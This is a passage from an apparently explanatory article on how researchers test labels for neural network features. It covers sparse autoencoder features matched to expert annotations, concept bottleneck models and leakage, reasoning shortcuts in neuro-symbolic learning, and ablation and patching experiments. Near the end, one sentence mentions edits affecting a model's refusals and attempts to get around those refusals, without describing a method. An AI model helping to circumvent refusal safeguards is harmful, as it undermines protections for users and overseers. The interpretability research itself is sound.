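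A good match to the annotations did not guarantee a good score on the edited pairs. Untrained SAEs match annotations better as they get larger, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted that effect first. Even then, for one SAE design trained on CLIP's activations of bird pictures, matching improved up to a dictionary of 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries seem to have contained more features that correlate with an attribute without responding to it. But across all the CLIP designs and sizes, the two scores tended to rise together on synCUB, and the decline was milder with DINOv2.

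For example, the top four pictures for the feature that best matched "sports ball" all involved tennis, and one had no visible ball. The features matched to "orange upperparts" fired strongly on birds whose orange plumage was on their undersides. "Tennis" and "orange" would be better first guesses for what these features represent, and edited pictures could test both.

The pairs are not perfectly controlled. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the synCUB pairs that had passed the automatic filter. Features matched to attributes that should not have changed still switched on or off about 21% of the time on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues call this low, but 21% seems high for a test meant to change only one thing. The editor may have caused some of this switching. The test still provides much stronger evidence than an F1 score alone, because a feature that merely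 occurs alongside the attribute should usually fail it.

### When the experts are wrong or disagree

So far, the annotations have served as the correct answers, which penalizes a feature for finding sites that the experts missed. If curators have marked only 100 of 125 real zinc-binding sites, a feature that fires on all 125 and nothing else will have a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, because the 25 unmarked sites count as false positives.

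Simon and Zou found apparent cases of missing labels. Feature f/939 fires on one amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists the motif for that protein. This is good evidence of a missing label, though the InterPro entry shows only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, and nobody tested the site in a laboratory. Another feature suggested binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, but Simon and Zou say these sites need further validation.

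A false positive doesn't always mean that an annotation is missing. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, has a feature, f/19746, that fires on prophages, the viral DNA that sits inside bacterial genomes. It also fires on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their immune system, even when researchers scramble the sequence of those pieces. The scrambled pieces are no longer viral DNA, so the feature must be responding partly to the DNA around them.

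*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, the signal scored an average of 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.11 higher than the classifier. The feature is clearly related to prophages, but "prophage" is a less accurate label than the original examples suggested.

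Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions that at least two of the DNA models they tested had flagged as prophages but that weren't annotated as such. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 possible ones. The rest showed only weak signs of viral origin, were other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. So the annotations were incomplete, but most of the unexplained detections weren't clear prophages. The detections came from many models, so they aren't direct evidence of what f/19746 represents, but they suggest that "mobile DNA" is a label worth testing.

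The claims about Evo 2 are worded more carefully in the published paper than in the preprint. The preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, states that the model "autonomously learns" features such as prophage regions. The published version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, refers instead to representations "associated with" them, which is what a match to annotations can support.

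Some annotations are made without checking the thing they describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares features of a small DNA model with sites on human chromosome 14 where certain proteins are predicted to bind. The predictions come from a database and are based on known sequence patterns. A feature that matches these sites perfectly may track the patterns, but we still wouldn't know whether it tracks binding. In Putnam's terms, an annotation like this is closer to a stereotype than to a test of the thing's nature.

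Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. Joann Elmore and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, compared the readings of 115 pathologists with diagnoses agreed on by a panel of specialists. The readings matched about 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. A feature for atypia could therefore score badly against one pathologist's annotations and well against the panel's. A high score against a single pathologist might mean that the feature tracks that pathologist's threshold for diagnosing atypia.

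A high F1 on medical text may not involve a clinician's annotations. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on a language model's activations for about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They report an F1 of 1.00 for a feature labelled "infectious mononucleosis" and 0.94 for one labelled "taste sensations". A language model judged these automatic tests, so the scores don't measure agreement with doctors about which patients have mononucleosis. Another feature, labelled "Lapse feature", scored 0.97, with examples about prolapse of a heart valve and of the uterus. A doctor might well approve the label "prolapse" after reading them, but the feature should first be tested on "relapse" and "collapse" to see whether it responds to those words too.

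### Laboratory measurements

Laboratory experiments can provide a standard that doesn't depend on what curators have chosen to mark. In deep mutational scanning, researchers change a protein one amino acid at a time and measure the effect of each change, for example on the protein's stability. Hou and colleagues used 177 such datasets to estimate the importance of each position. For each dataset, they looked for the feature whose activation correlated best with importance. The median correlation was 0.41 for their SAE, which was trained with an extra term that rewards similar activations at nearby positions, and 0.33 for an SAE trained without that term. Picking the best of 40,960 features inflates both figures, but the comparison between them is fairer because both SAEs had the same advantage.

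In their other test, they selected the 1,404 features that together best predicted stability measurements for part of a set of 412 protein domains. They then used these features to predict the stability of the remaining domains, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with the first group. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.61 with the measurements. Using all the features gave 0.44 across the whole set. The selected features therefore carry information about stability. But the experiment doesn't show that any one of them means "stable", since a group of features for helices, packing and charge could predict stability just as well.

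Laboratory tests that start with an unexplained feature are harder to find. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* identifies previously uncharacterised amino acids that may help small antibodies withstand heat, but calls them candidates. *SAE-RNA* (2025) concludes that its matches to known RNA structures do not yet establish new biological concepts. To test a candidate amino acid, a laboratory would have to make the protein with and without it and compare how well each version withstands heat. A positive result would show that the network had picked up something real about proteins, and would give biologists a reason to name it. They would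 still need further tests to show that the feature responds to that property and not to something that usually comes with it.

The number of unexplained features is growing much faster than laboratories can investigate them. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a newer protein model whose SAE has 16,384 features, with activations already computed for 6.8 billion proteins. One response is to use the annotations during the SAE's training, as *ProtSAE* (2025) does, so that they shape the features as well as providing a test of them.

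### Features without a word

Fewer than a fifth of the features in Simon and Zou's SAEs match a Swiss-Prot concept. The others may be meaningless, or may represent something the database doesn't record. Feature f/8386, for example, has no matching Swiss-Prot annotation, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet described it as detecting a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure biologists had already named. Across 1,200 features, predictions based on descriptions like this had a median correlation of 0.72 with the features' actual peak activations in new proteins. The descriptions were about as accurate for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

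Other features may not correspond to anything experts have a name for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that networks often solve problems using concepts that aren't obvious to people. They also argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. If the conjecture is right, people should be able to learn at least some of the concepts they don't yet have.

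Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if another network could learn to use it from examples and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

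Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and tried again with puzzles they hadn't seen. All four did better the second time. This is encouraging, but four players is a very small sample, and they may have improved partly because they got used to AlphaZero's general style. The experiment measured only the moves they chose, so we don't know whether each player had learned the same concept as the network, or even the same concept as the other players.

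The chess experiment reverses the usual relation between expert and feature. Researchers using Swiss-Prot start with the biologists' annotation and check whether a feature fits it. In the chess experiment, AlphaZero's moves were the standard, and the grandmasters could be wrong. They were learning the feature's meaning, if there was one, and had no authority over it.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) argue that existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly, and that people should coin new ones, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. In one demonstration, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. They could then control the length of the model's answers by putting the word in a prompt.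 Another new word made the answers more varied.

These demonstrations involve getting a model to follow a human concept, which is easier than teaching people a machine's concept because people already know what a long answer is and can check whether they got one. To introduce a word for a concept that only the machine has, people would have to point at examples, much as Putnam's speaker points at a glass of water. Someone could show a grandmaster twenty positions that strongly activate an AlphaZero feature and say that the new word applies to these and to anything else of the same kind. Grandmasters could then become the word's experts, and weaker players could defer to them about which positions it covers. But two grandmasters might pick up different ideas that both fit all twenty positions, and they would need a position that fits only one of the ideas to find out which, if either, matches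 the feature.

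## Training a network on named concepts and expert rules

Engineers can start with named concepts and try to train a network to represent them. They list the concepts the network should use, assign a unit to each one, and train it to match human annotations. Since they choose the labels before training, nobody has to guess them from examples. But the engineers still have to check whether each unit has learned the concept it was assigned.

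### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older version of this idea for modern networks. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, $g$, turns an input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each named concept. The second, $f$, makes a prediction from those numbers alone. For a knee X-ray, $g$ grades ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and $f$ uses the grades to predict how severe the arthritis is.

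Each training example consists of an input $x$, annotations $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and the correct answer $y$. In joint training, the engineer adjusts both stages to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises units that disagree with the annotations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An engineer can also train the stages separately, either by training $f$ on the annotations or by training $g$ first and then $f$ on $g$'s outputs.

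Training a network to make its predictions through named concepts changed its accuracy only slightly. On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on the severity scale, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. In identifying bird species, the joint model was wrong on 19.9% of photographs and the ordinary network on 17.5%. The training also allowed the birds' attributes to be recovered more accurately from the network. The concept units disagreed with the bird annotations about 3% of the time, while simple classifiers that predicted the same attributes from the ordinary network's activations were wrong about 9% of the time.

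Koh and colleagues caution that a unit can score well by relying on misleading correlations if the test data contain the same ones as the training data. A hospital's stamp on the films of suspected cases could create such a correlation.

### Majority votes and radiologists

The annotations for birds and knees come from different kinds of knowledge. The bird task uses the CUB dataset, whose annotations of individual photographs are noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were annotated as having black wings, every crow in the training data got that annotation.

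These annotations are stereotypes in Putnam's sense, but unlike his, they don't allow for exceptions. An albino crow is labelled as having black wings, so training penalises a unit for correctly detecting white ones. The vote removes genuine exceptions along with annotators' mistakes, so it also misdescribes young birds, and females whose plumage differs from the males'.

The 112 attributes now depend only on the species, so they add no information about an individual bird beyond its species name. A unit could therefore fit the "black wings" annotations perfectly by recognising crows from their beaks. Its label would be wrong, and no training example would show the error.

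Radiologists graded each of the 36,369 knee X-rays individually, so two knees with equally severe arthritis can have different annotations. They also use these findings to judge severity, so the findings are a sensible choice of concepts. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a set of chest X-rays whose 13 concepts illustrate the division of linguistic labour. A non-expert can recognise a fracture or a support device, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and other findings need a radiologist. The annotations come from radiologists' written reports, so a unit learns what radiologists report, which may differ a little from what is in the patient's chest.

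$\lambda$ determines how firmly training imposes any of this. Koh and colleagues set it to 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values and reports that its results depend heavily on the choice.

### Leakage

Suppose a unit labelled "bone spur" outputs 0.9 for knees with spurs and severe arthritis, 0.7 for knees with spurs and mild arthritis, and less than 0.5 for knees without spurs. If values above 0.5 count as "spur", the unit is always right. But the second stage receives the number itself, and can tell severe from mild arthritis by whether it is nearer 0.9 or 0.7. This is called leakage, in which a concept unit carries extra information that helps the prediction.

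Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards the first stage for anything that improves the final answer. In the bird task, the joint model had a lower species error than the sequentially trained model (19.9% against 24.3%), but its concept error was only slightly lower (3.1% against 3.4%). Leakage may explain part of this gain, though small improvements on many attributes could also add up.

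One way to detect leakage is to look for accuracy that is too good. If two species have the same 112 attributes, the best anyone could do from the true attributes is to guess between them, so a model that reliably tells them apart is getting information from somewhere else. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

$$\Lambda = \max\left(\text{ACC}_f - \text{ACC}_{\text{Optimal}},\; 0\right),$$

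where $\text{ACC}_f$ is the model's accuracy and $\text{ACC}_{\text{Optimal}}$ is the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. A model that leaks but makes other mistakes can stay below this ceiling, so a score of zero doesn't clear it.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage directly, as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the true concept does, averaged over concepts. In a single training run of each design, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098. This fits the claim in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that these richer representations tend to make leakage worse. An energy-based design had the lowest score, 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its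 concepts, so its concept units reveal very little about how it reaches an answer.

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the second stage uses it, so that 0.9 and 0.7 both become yes. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, and a unit can still give a wrong "yes" when that improves the final answer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts can influence one another and the answer, and reports less leakage as a result.

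*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a newer design in two ways. The first test shuffles the concepts to remove their meanings. A model that relies on those meanings should then do no better than chance (10% with ten classes). The second test replaces the model's predicted concepts with the true ones, which should reduce its accuracy if it had been relying on extra information in its predictions. The new design passed both tests. An older design based on CLIP similarity scores leaked strongly, because its second stage predicted the class from the exact values of the concept units.

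### Responding to the wrong part of the image

A unit can also fail without leaking, by responding to the wrong part of the picture. If most species with black wings in the training data also have black tails, a wing-colour unit that responds to tails will still match nearly all the annotations. Researchers call this a failure of locality.

Annotating each picture separately helps only with correlations that hold between species but not between individuals. For example, if bone spurs usually occur in knees with a narrowed joint, a unit trained to detect spurs can still get most cases right from the width of the joint gap.

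Edited bird pictures like those described earlier could be used to test whether a concept unit responds to the right body part. Recolouring the wings should change the output of a wing-colour unit, but recolouring the tail should not. Concept accuracy alone would not show that a unit responds to the wrong part, as the "orange upperparts" features did when they fired on orange undersides.

Engineers can enforce some locality by restricting each unit's input to part of the image. If a picture contains two handwritten digits, they can split it in half and run the same network on each half, so that the output for the left digit can't depend on the right one. Street scenes are harder, because a person or another network has to draw a box around every object, and that network makes mistakes. Even when a photo is cropped to a single bird, the unit meant to detect the wing can still respond to the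 tail.

### Training on a rule

Annotating every concept in every picture is expensive, but experts can often state a rule that connects the concepts to the answer. For a self-driving car, the rule might be to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In neuro-symbolic training, engineers build the rule into the network's second stage and give the network only pictures and correct answers. The first stage must learn to detect pedestrians without labels showing which pictures contain them.

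Let $\beta(c)$ be the answer that the rule gives for a combination of concepts $c$. A common design computes the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c)=y} p(c \mid x)$$

Training raises the probability of the correct answer. The sum treats all the combinations that lead to "stop" alike, so a network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light is not penalized. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. It does no harm while the rule stays the same, but they imagine reusing the first stage in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency and would therefore drive at pedestrians it had classified as red lights.

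Rules can also be too easy to satisfy. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P then Q" by never predicting P. For example, a car that never detects pedestrians satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop." This is especially risky when the engineer has few correct answers to train on and relies mainly on the rule.

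### Swapped bits and shifted digits

Suppose that each input shows two handwritten bits and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The same reader handles both bits. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout gives the right answer every time:

| Bits in the picture | Correct answer | Swapped reading | Answer from the swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
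| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible input, so more training data of this kind can't help. The reader tells the two bits apart perfectly but swaps their names. One annotated picture of a 1 would be enough to fix this.

Addition behaves differently. Suppose that the training data contain only $0+1=1$ and $0+2=2$, and let $a(d)$ be the value that the reader assigns to a picture of the digit $d$. Training requires

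$$a(0)+a(1)=1, \qquad a(0)+a(2)=2.$$

The correct reading works, and so does reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1, since $1+0=1$ and $1+1=2$. No other reading works, because $a(0)$ can't be more than 1.

This time, more data of the same kind solves the problem. The wrong reading gives $0+1=1$ for a picture of 1 and 2, so adding the example $1+2=3$ rules it out. Without that example, renaming the reader's outputs wouldn't have been enough to repair it, because it had merged 0 and 2 into one value and no change of labels can separate them.

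### Counting the readings

These examples fit a general definition. For each true combination of concepts $g$, let $\alpha(g)$ be the combination that the network reads. Let $S$ be the set of true combinations that occur in training. The reading $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the correct one, if the network is able to learn it, and if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \in S.$$

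Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the readings that satisfy this condition. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of readings that the network could learn, the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \in S\big] - 1.$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final subtraction removes the correct reading. The formula covers readings that always give the same output for the same concepts. It assumes that a picture determines which concepts are in it and that those concepts determine the answer.

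For two-bit XOR, a network that reads both bits together could learn $4^4 = 256$ readings. Each of the four inputs can go to either of the two combinations that have the right answer, so $2^4 = 16$ readings answer every input correctly, and 15 of them are shortcuts. A shared reader for single bits has four possible readings. The two constant ones fail, leaving the correct reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1. With three bits read together, each of the eight inputs can go to any of four combinations, so there are $4^8 - 1 = 65{,}535$ shortcuts.

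The formula also shows how an engineer can reduce shortcuts. A larger $S$ adds conditions, a more restrictive design shrinks $\mathcal{A}$, and an extra term in the training objective can exclude readings that would otherwise pass. The number of shortcuts also depends heavily on the rule. For two yes-or-no concepts, the rule $2C_1 + C_2$ gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so it allows no shortcuts if all four occur in training. The rule "$C_1$ or $C_2$" gives the same answer for three of them, so a network can confuse those three and still answer correctly.

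Counting reasoning shortcuts exactly soon becomes impractical. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved that even deciding whether a set of rules allows only one reading of the concepts is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. Their program checks this before a network is trained. A 2024 tool called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts.

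### When one reading is left

If the count is zero, training on answers can be enough. According to a theorem in Marconato and colleagues' survey, every network that then fits the training distribution as well as possible has learned the intended concepts, provided the second stage also meets one condition. When it receives a mixture of two readings that lead to different answers, its most likely answer must always be less probable than it would be under the better of the two. The common design above meets this condition.

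For a shared reader, the simpler condition to check is that the rule gives different answers for inputs made entirely of one value and inputs made entirely of another. Addition meets this condition, because a pair of identical digits gives $a(d)+a(d)=2d$, and so $a(d)=d$. Two-bit XOR doesn't, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0, but three-bit XOR does, because 0, 0, 0 gives 0 and 1, 1, 1 gives 1. When the condition holds, the survey also bounds the reader's error for networks that make some mistakes. With two digits, this bound shrinks with the square root of the error on the sums, so getting the sums wrong a hundred times less often lowers the bound only tenfold.

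Takemura and colleagues treat the readings as solutions to a puzzle. In their example, four units should stand for the digits 0 to 3, with no digit used twice. The rules state that the first and last units add up to 3, and that the middle two do as well. There are eight solutions. Adding the fact that the second unit stands for 1 forces the third to be 2, and leaves two solutions that differ in which of the outer units is 0. (The paper gives four, which is the right number only if two units may stand for the same digit.)

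Takemura and colleagues show that ruling out swaps between any two concepts is necessary but not sufficient to fix the concepts' meanings. Suppose that three units stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules state only that each unit's value is one more than the previous unit's, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one doesn't. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) explains that shortcuts such as these shifted readings are the same failure if they differ only by a symmetry of the rules, so training and tests can treat them as one.

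Even a count of zero does not fully fix a concept's meaning. The theorem guarantees that the reader outputs 1 only for pictures of 1 that could turn up in training. If all of those have a thin stroke, the reader may depend on the thin stroke and fail on a thick one. The theorem also assumes that the engineer listed the right concepts. Within those limits, experts who know only a rule about the answers can fix how a network reads its inputs, which a list of typical examples could not do.

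### Learning the rule as well

The second stage of an ordinary concept bottleneck model learns how to combine the concepts instead of following a fixed rule. If the model is also trained without concept annotations, it can get the concepts wrong, the rule wrong, or both, and still answer correctly. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call these cases joint reasoning shortcuts. They don't count a renaming of the concepts as a mistake if the learned rule undoes it.

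Their main task is to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With a small range of digits, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the network learns it. The equivalent theorem still guarantees that training recovers both the concepts and the rule if there are no joint shortcuts, but this condition is much harder to meet.

In one experiment, researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on every type of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can answer correctly on all the training pairs by reading each digit as 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtracting the second value from the first. On the missing pairs, this gives $0-1=-1$, which isn't a valid answer. The model's F1 for its answers was 0.99 on the types of pair it was trained on and 0.01 on the missing type. Annotating every digit raised F1 on the missing type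 only to 0.40, since the network could still learn the wrong rule. It rose to 0.97 when the researchers also trained the model's second stage on the correct rule.

### What happens in practice

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested how often training finds the shortcuts that are possible in theory. They trained three neuro-symbolic designs on three-bit XOR until they had 30 accurate models of each, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. On sums of two digits, with every combination in the training data, between 83% and 100% of the accurate models had learned one. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, no accurate model of any design learned a shortcut on either task.

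Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In another task, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, half with two even digits and half with two odd digits. A network could then read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get the sums right. For example, $4+8$ and $5+7$ both make 12. The networks' F1 was between 0.85 and 0.99 for the sums but at most 0.003 for the digits.

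Shortcuts can also merge concepts. In Bortolotti and colleagues' tests on the odd-or-even task, two designs that had to learn the rule used only about two of the ten digit values on average. Their F1 was 0.94 or higher for the answers but 0.07 for the digits. Even a design that had the correct rule from the start reached only 0.43 for the digits. This makes sense because the answer depends only on whether each digit is odd.

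*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a network that learned good concepts on one task and lost them on a second, because a shortcut fitted both tasks. A label that was correct when tested may therefore be wrong after further training, without any drop in accuracy.

### What the remedies cost

Several remedies can reduce the number of shortcuts. The survey compares them, and these are the main ones:

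| Remedy | Readings it can exclude | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate the concepts | any that disagree with the annotations | expert time, and possibly examples of every combination of concepts |
| Add to the rule | any that break the new condition | expertise, and the original rule may leave nothing to add, as with addition |
| Train on several tasks at once | any that fail one of the tasks | answers for every task, and no general way to tell which tasks are enough |
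| Anchor each concept to a few annotated examples | any that put those examples in the wrong group | works only if the cases of each concept lie close together in the network |
| Rebuild the input from the concepts | those that merge different concepts | a second network, and it leaves swaps untouched |
| Process each object separately | those that mix up concepts from different objects | somebody has to locate the objects |

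In one of the 2023 experiments, using several tasks greatly improved how well networks identified individual digits. Networks that learned only to add a few pairs of digits had an F1 of about zero for the digits themselves, while those that learned to add and multiply the same pairs scored at least 0.98.

But it is easy to misjudge which tasks are enough. If the training data contain only two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, then learning their sums and products doesn't rule out every wrong reading. Exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same goes for 3 and 2. The survey nevertheless concludes that only the correct reading fits. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger, would rule out both exchanges. The survey discusses that task only in combination with sums, which also leaves a shortcut.

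Anchoring concepts to examples resembles Putnam's story about pointing at a glass of water. An expert labels a few pictures for each concept, and the network assigns a new picture to the concept whose examples it most resembles. According to the survey, this has removed the shortcuts on digits and simple artificial scenes but not on real driving footage. The expert chooses the examples, but the network compares pictures in its own activation space. If its activations for pedestrians and red lights are close together, a few pictures of each may not be enough to separate them.

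Training a network on concept annotations can make it worse at its main task. In BDD-OIA, a driving dataset, a network has to choose among four actions from real street scenes, using 21 concepts and a set of safety rules. Marconato and colleagues trained a neuro-symbolic model on the actions alone and got an F1 of 0.714 for the actions and 0.394 for the concepts. Adding concept annotations raised the concept score to 0.605 but lowered the action score to 0.682. Some of the original action score may have come from interpretations of the concepts that conflict with the annotations. In many scenes where turning left was correct, the annotations also wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the trained units made the same mistake.

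When removing every shortcut is impractical, the next best thing is a network that is uncertain about the concepts it can't determine. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over all the readings that fit the data equally well. In the XOR example, a picture of 1 and 0 should get a probability of one half for (1, 0) and one half for (0, 1). Many designs can't represent this distribution because they predict each bit independently. If each bit is 1 with probability one half, the network gives all four pairs a probability of one quarter, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it gets the XOR right only half the time.

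One way to address this is to train five to ten versions of the first stage, push them towards different shortcuts, and average their outputs. If one version confuses pedestrians with red lights and another doesn't, the average will be uncertain about both concepts but still confident about green lights. The engineer can then ask experts to annotate only the uncertain cases. According to the survey, this needs fewer annotations than choosing cases by the uncertainty of a single network, which tends to be confident about its concepts even when they are wrong.

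## Changing a feature to see what it does

Comparing a feature with examples, annotations or rules shows what it correlates with, but not how the network uses it. To find that out, researchers change the feature while the network is running and see how the output changes.

Researchers can remove the feature (ablation) by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over similar inputs. If the network uses the feature and the label is right, the network should do worse only on tasks that depend on the labelled concept. Researchers can also amplify the feature (steering), as in the experiments with the Golden Gate Bridge and with coffee, to see what it can make the network produce.

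Researchers can also replace the feature's value with the one it had on a different input (patching). For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the activations of one component, and insert them while the model completes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Replacement often tests a label better than removal does, because researchers can use the label to predict a particular new answer rather than just a worse one.

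In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found intermediate features that they labelled "Texas". When they replaced these with features labelled "California", the answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorised link would not pass through the "Texas" features, so this is good evidence that the model uses them. The researchers concluded that the model also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

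The result still fits more than one label for the features, such as "Texas" or the narrower "the capital to name is the Texan one". Making the same replacement in other questions would help to decide between them. If "Texas" is right, the model's answer when asked for the largest city in the state containing Dallas should change from Houston to Los Angeles.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about refusals. If an edit changes how often a model refuses requests, we can conclude that editing there affects refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the edit has found *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work on new attempts to get around the model's refusals.

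### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, so anyone who edits a feature has to decide what to do with the part that the SAE leaves out. Let $h$ be the network's activations at one point, $z$ the activations of the SAE's features, $D$ the matrix of decoder directions and $b$ an offset. The reconstruction is $b + Dz$, which leaves the error

$$e = h - (b + Dz).$$

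Suppose a researcher changes the feature activations from $z$ to $z'$. Putting $b + Dz'$ back into the network would make two changes at once, because it would also delete $e$. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the error contained up to 35% of the variance, so deleting it could change the output a good deal even if $z'$ were the same as $z$. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend adding the error back:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = b + Dz' + h - b - Dz = h + D(z' - z).$$

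Changing only feature $j$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ times that feature's direction to the original activations. Setting $\delta = -z_j$ removes the feature. If $z' = z$, the network behaves exactly as before.

If the researcher keeps the error, it may still contain some of the information they meant to change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, check for this by replacing the activations with their average plus the error. If the network can still do the task, the SAE has missed something the task depends on.

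The edited activations may also be unlike any the network normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest using values that occur naturally, comparing the edit with one of the same size in another direction, and measuring effects on outputs that should stay the same.

### An edit that works by the wrong route

Even an edit that produces exactly the predicted answer can mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output $y$:

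$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$. It would depend on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is zero on every input.

Suppose a researcher thinks the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$, carries the input. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces the value along $v$ with the value from a run on 5.

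1. On input 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), so the value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. On input 5, they are (5, 0, 5), and the value is $5/\sqrt{2}$.
2. The difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$.
3. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The output matches the researcher's prediction, but $h_3$ still holds 1. The two inputs differ along $v$ only because of $h_1$, which can't affect the output. The edit transfers that difference to $h_2$, which can affect it. Replacing $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would have changed nothing.

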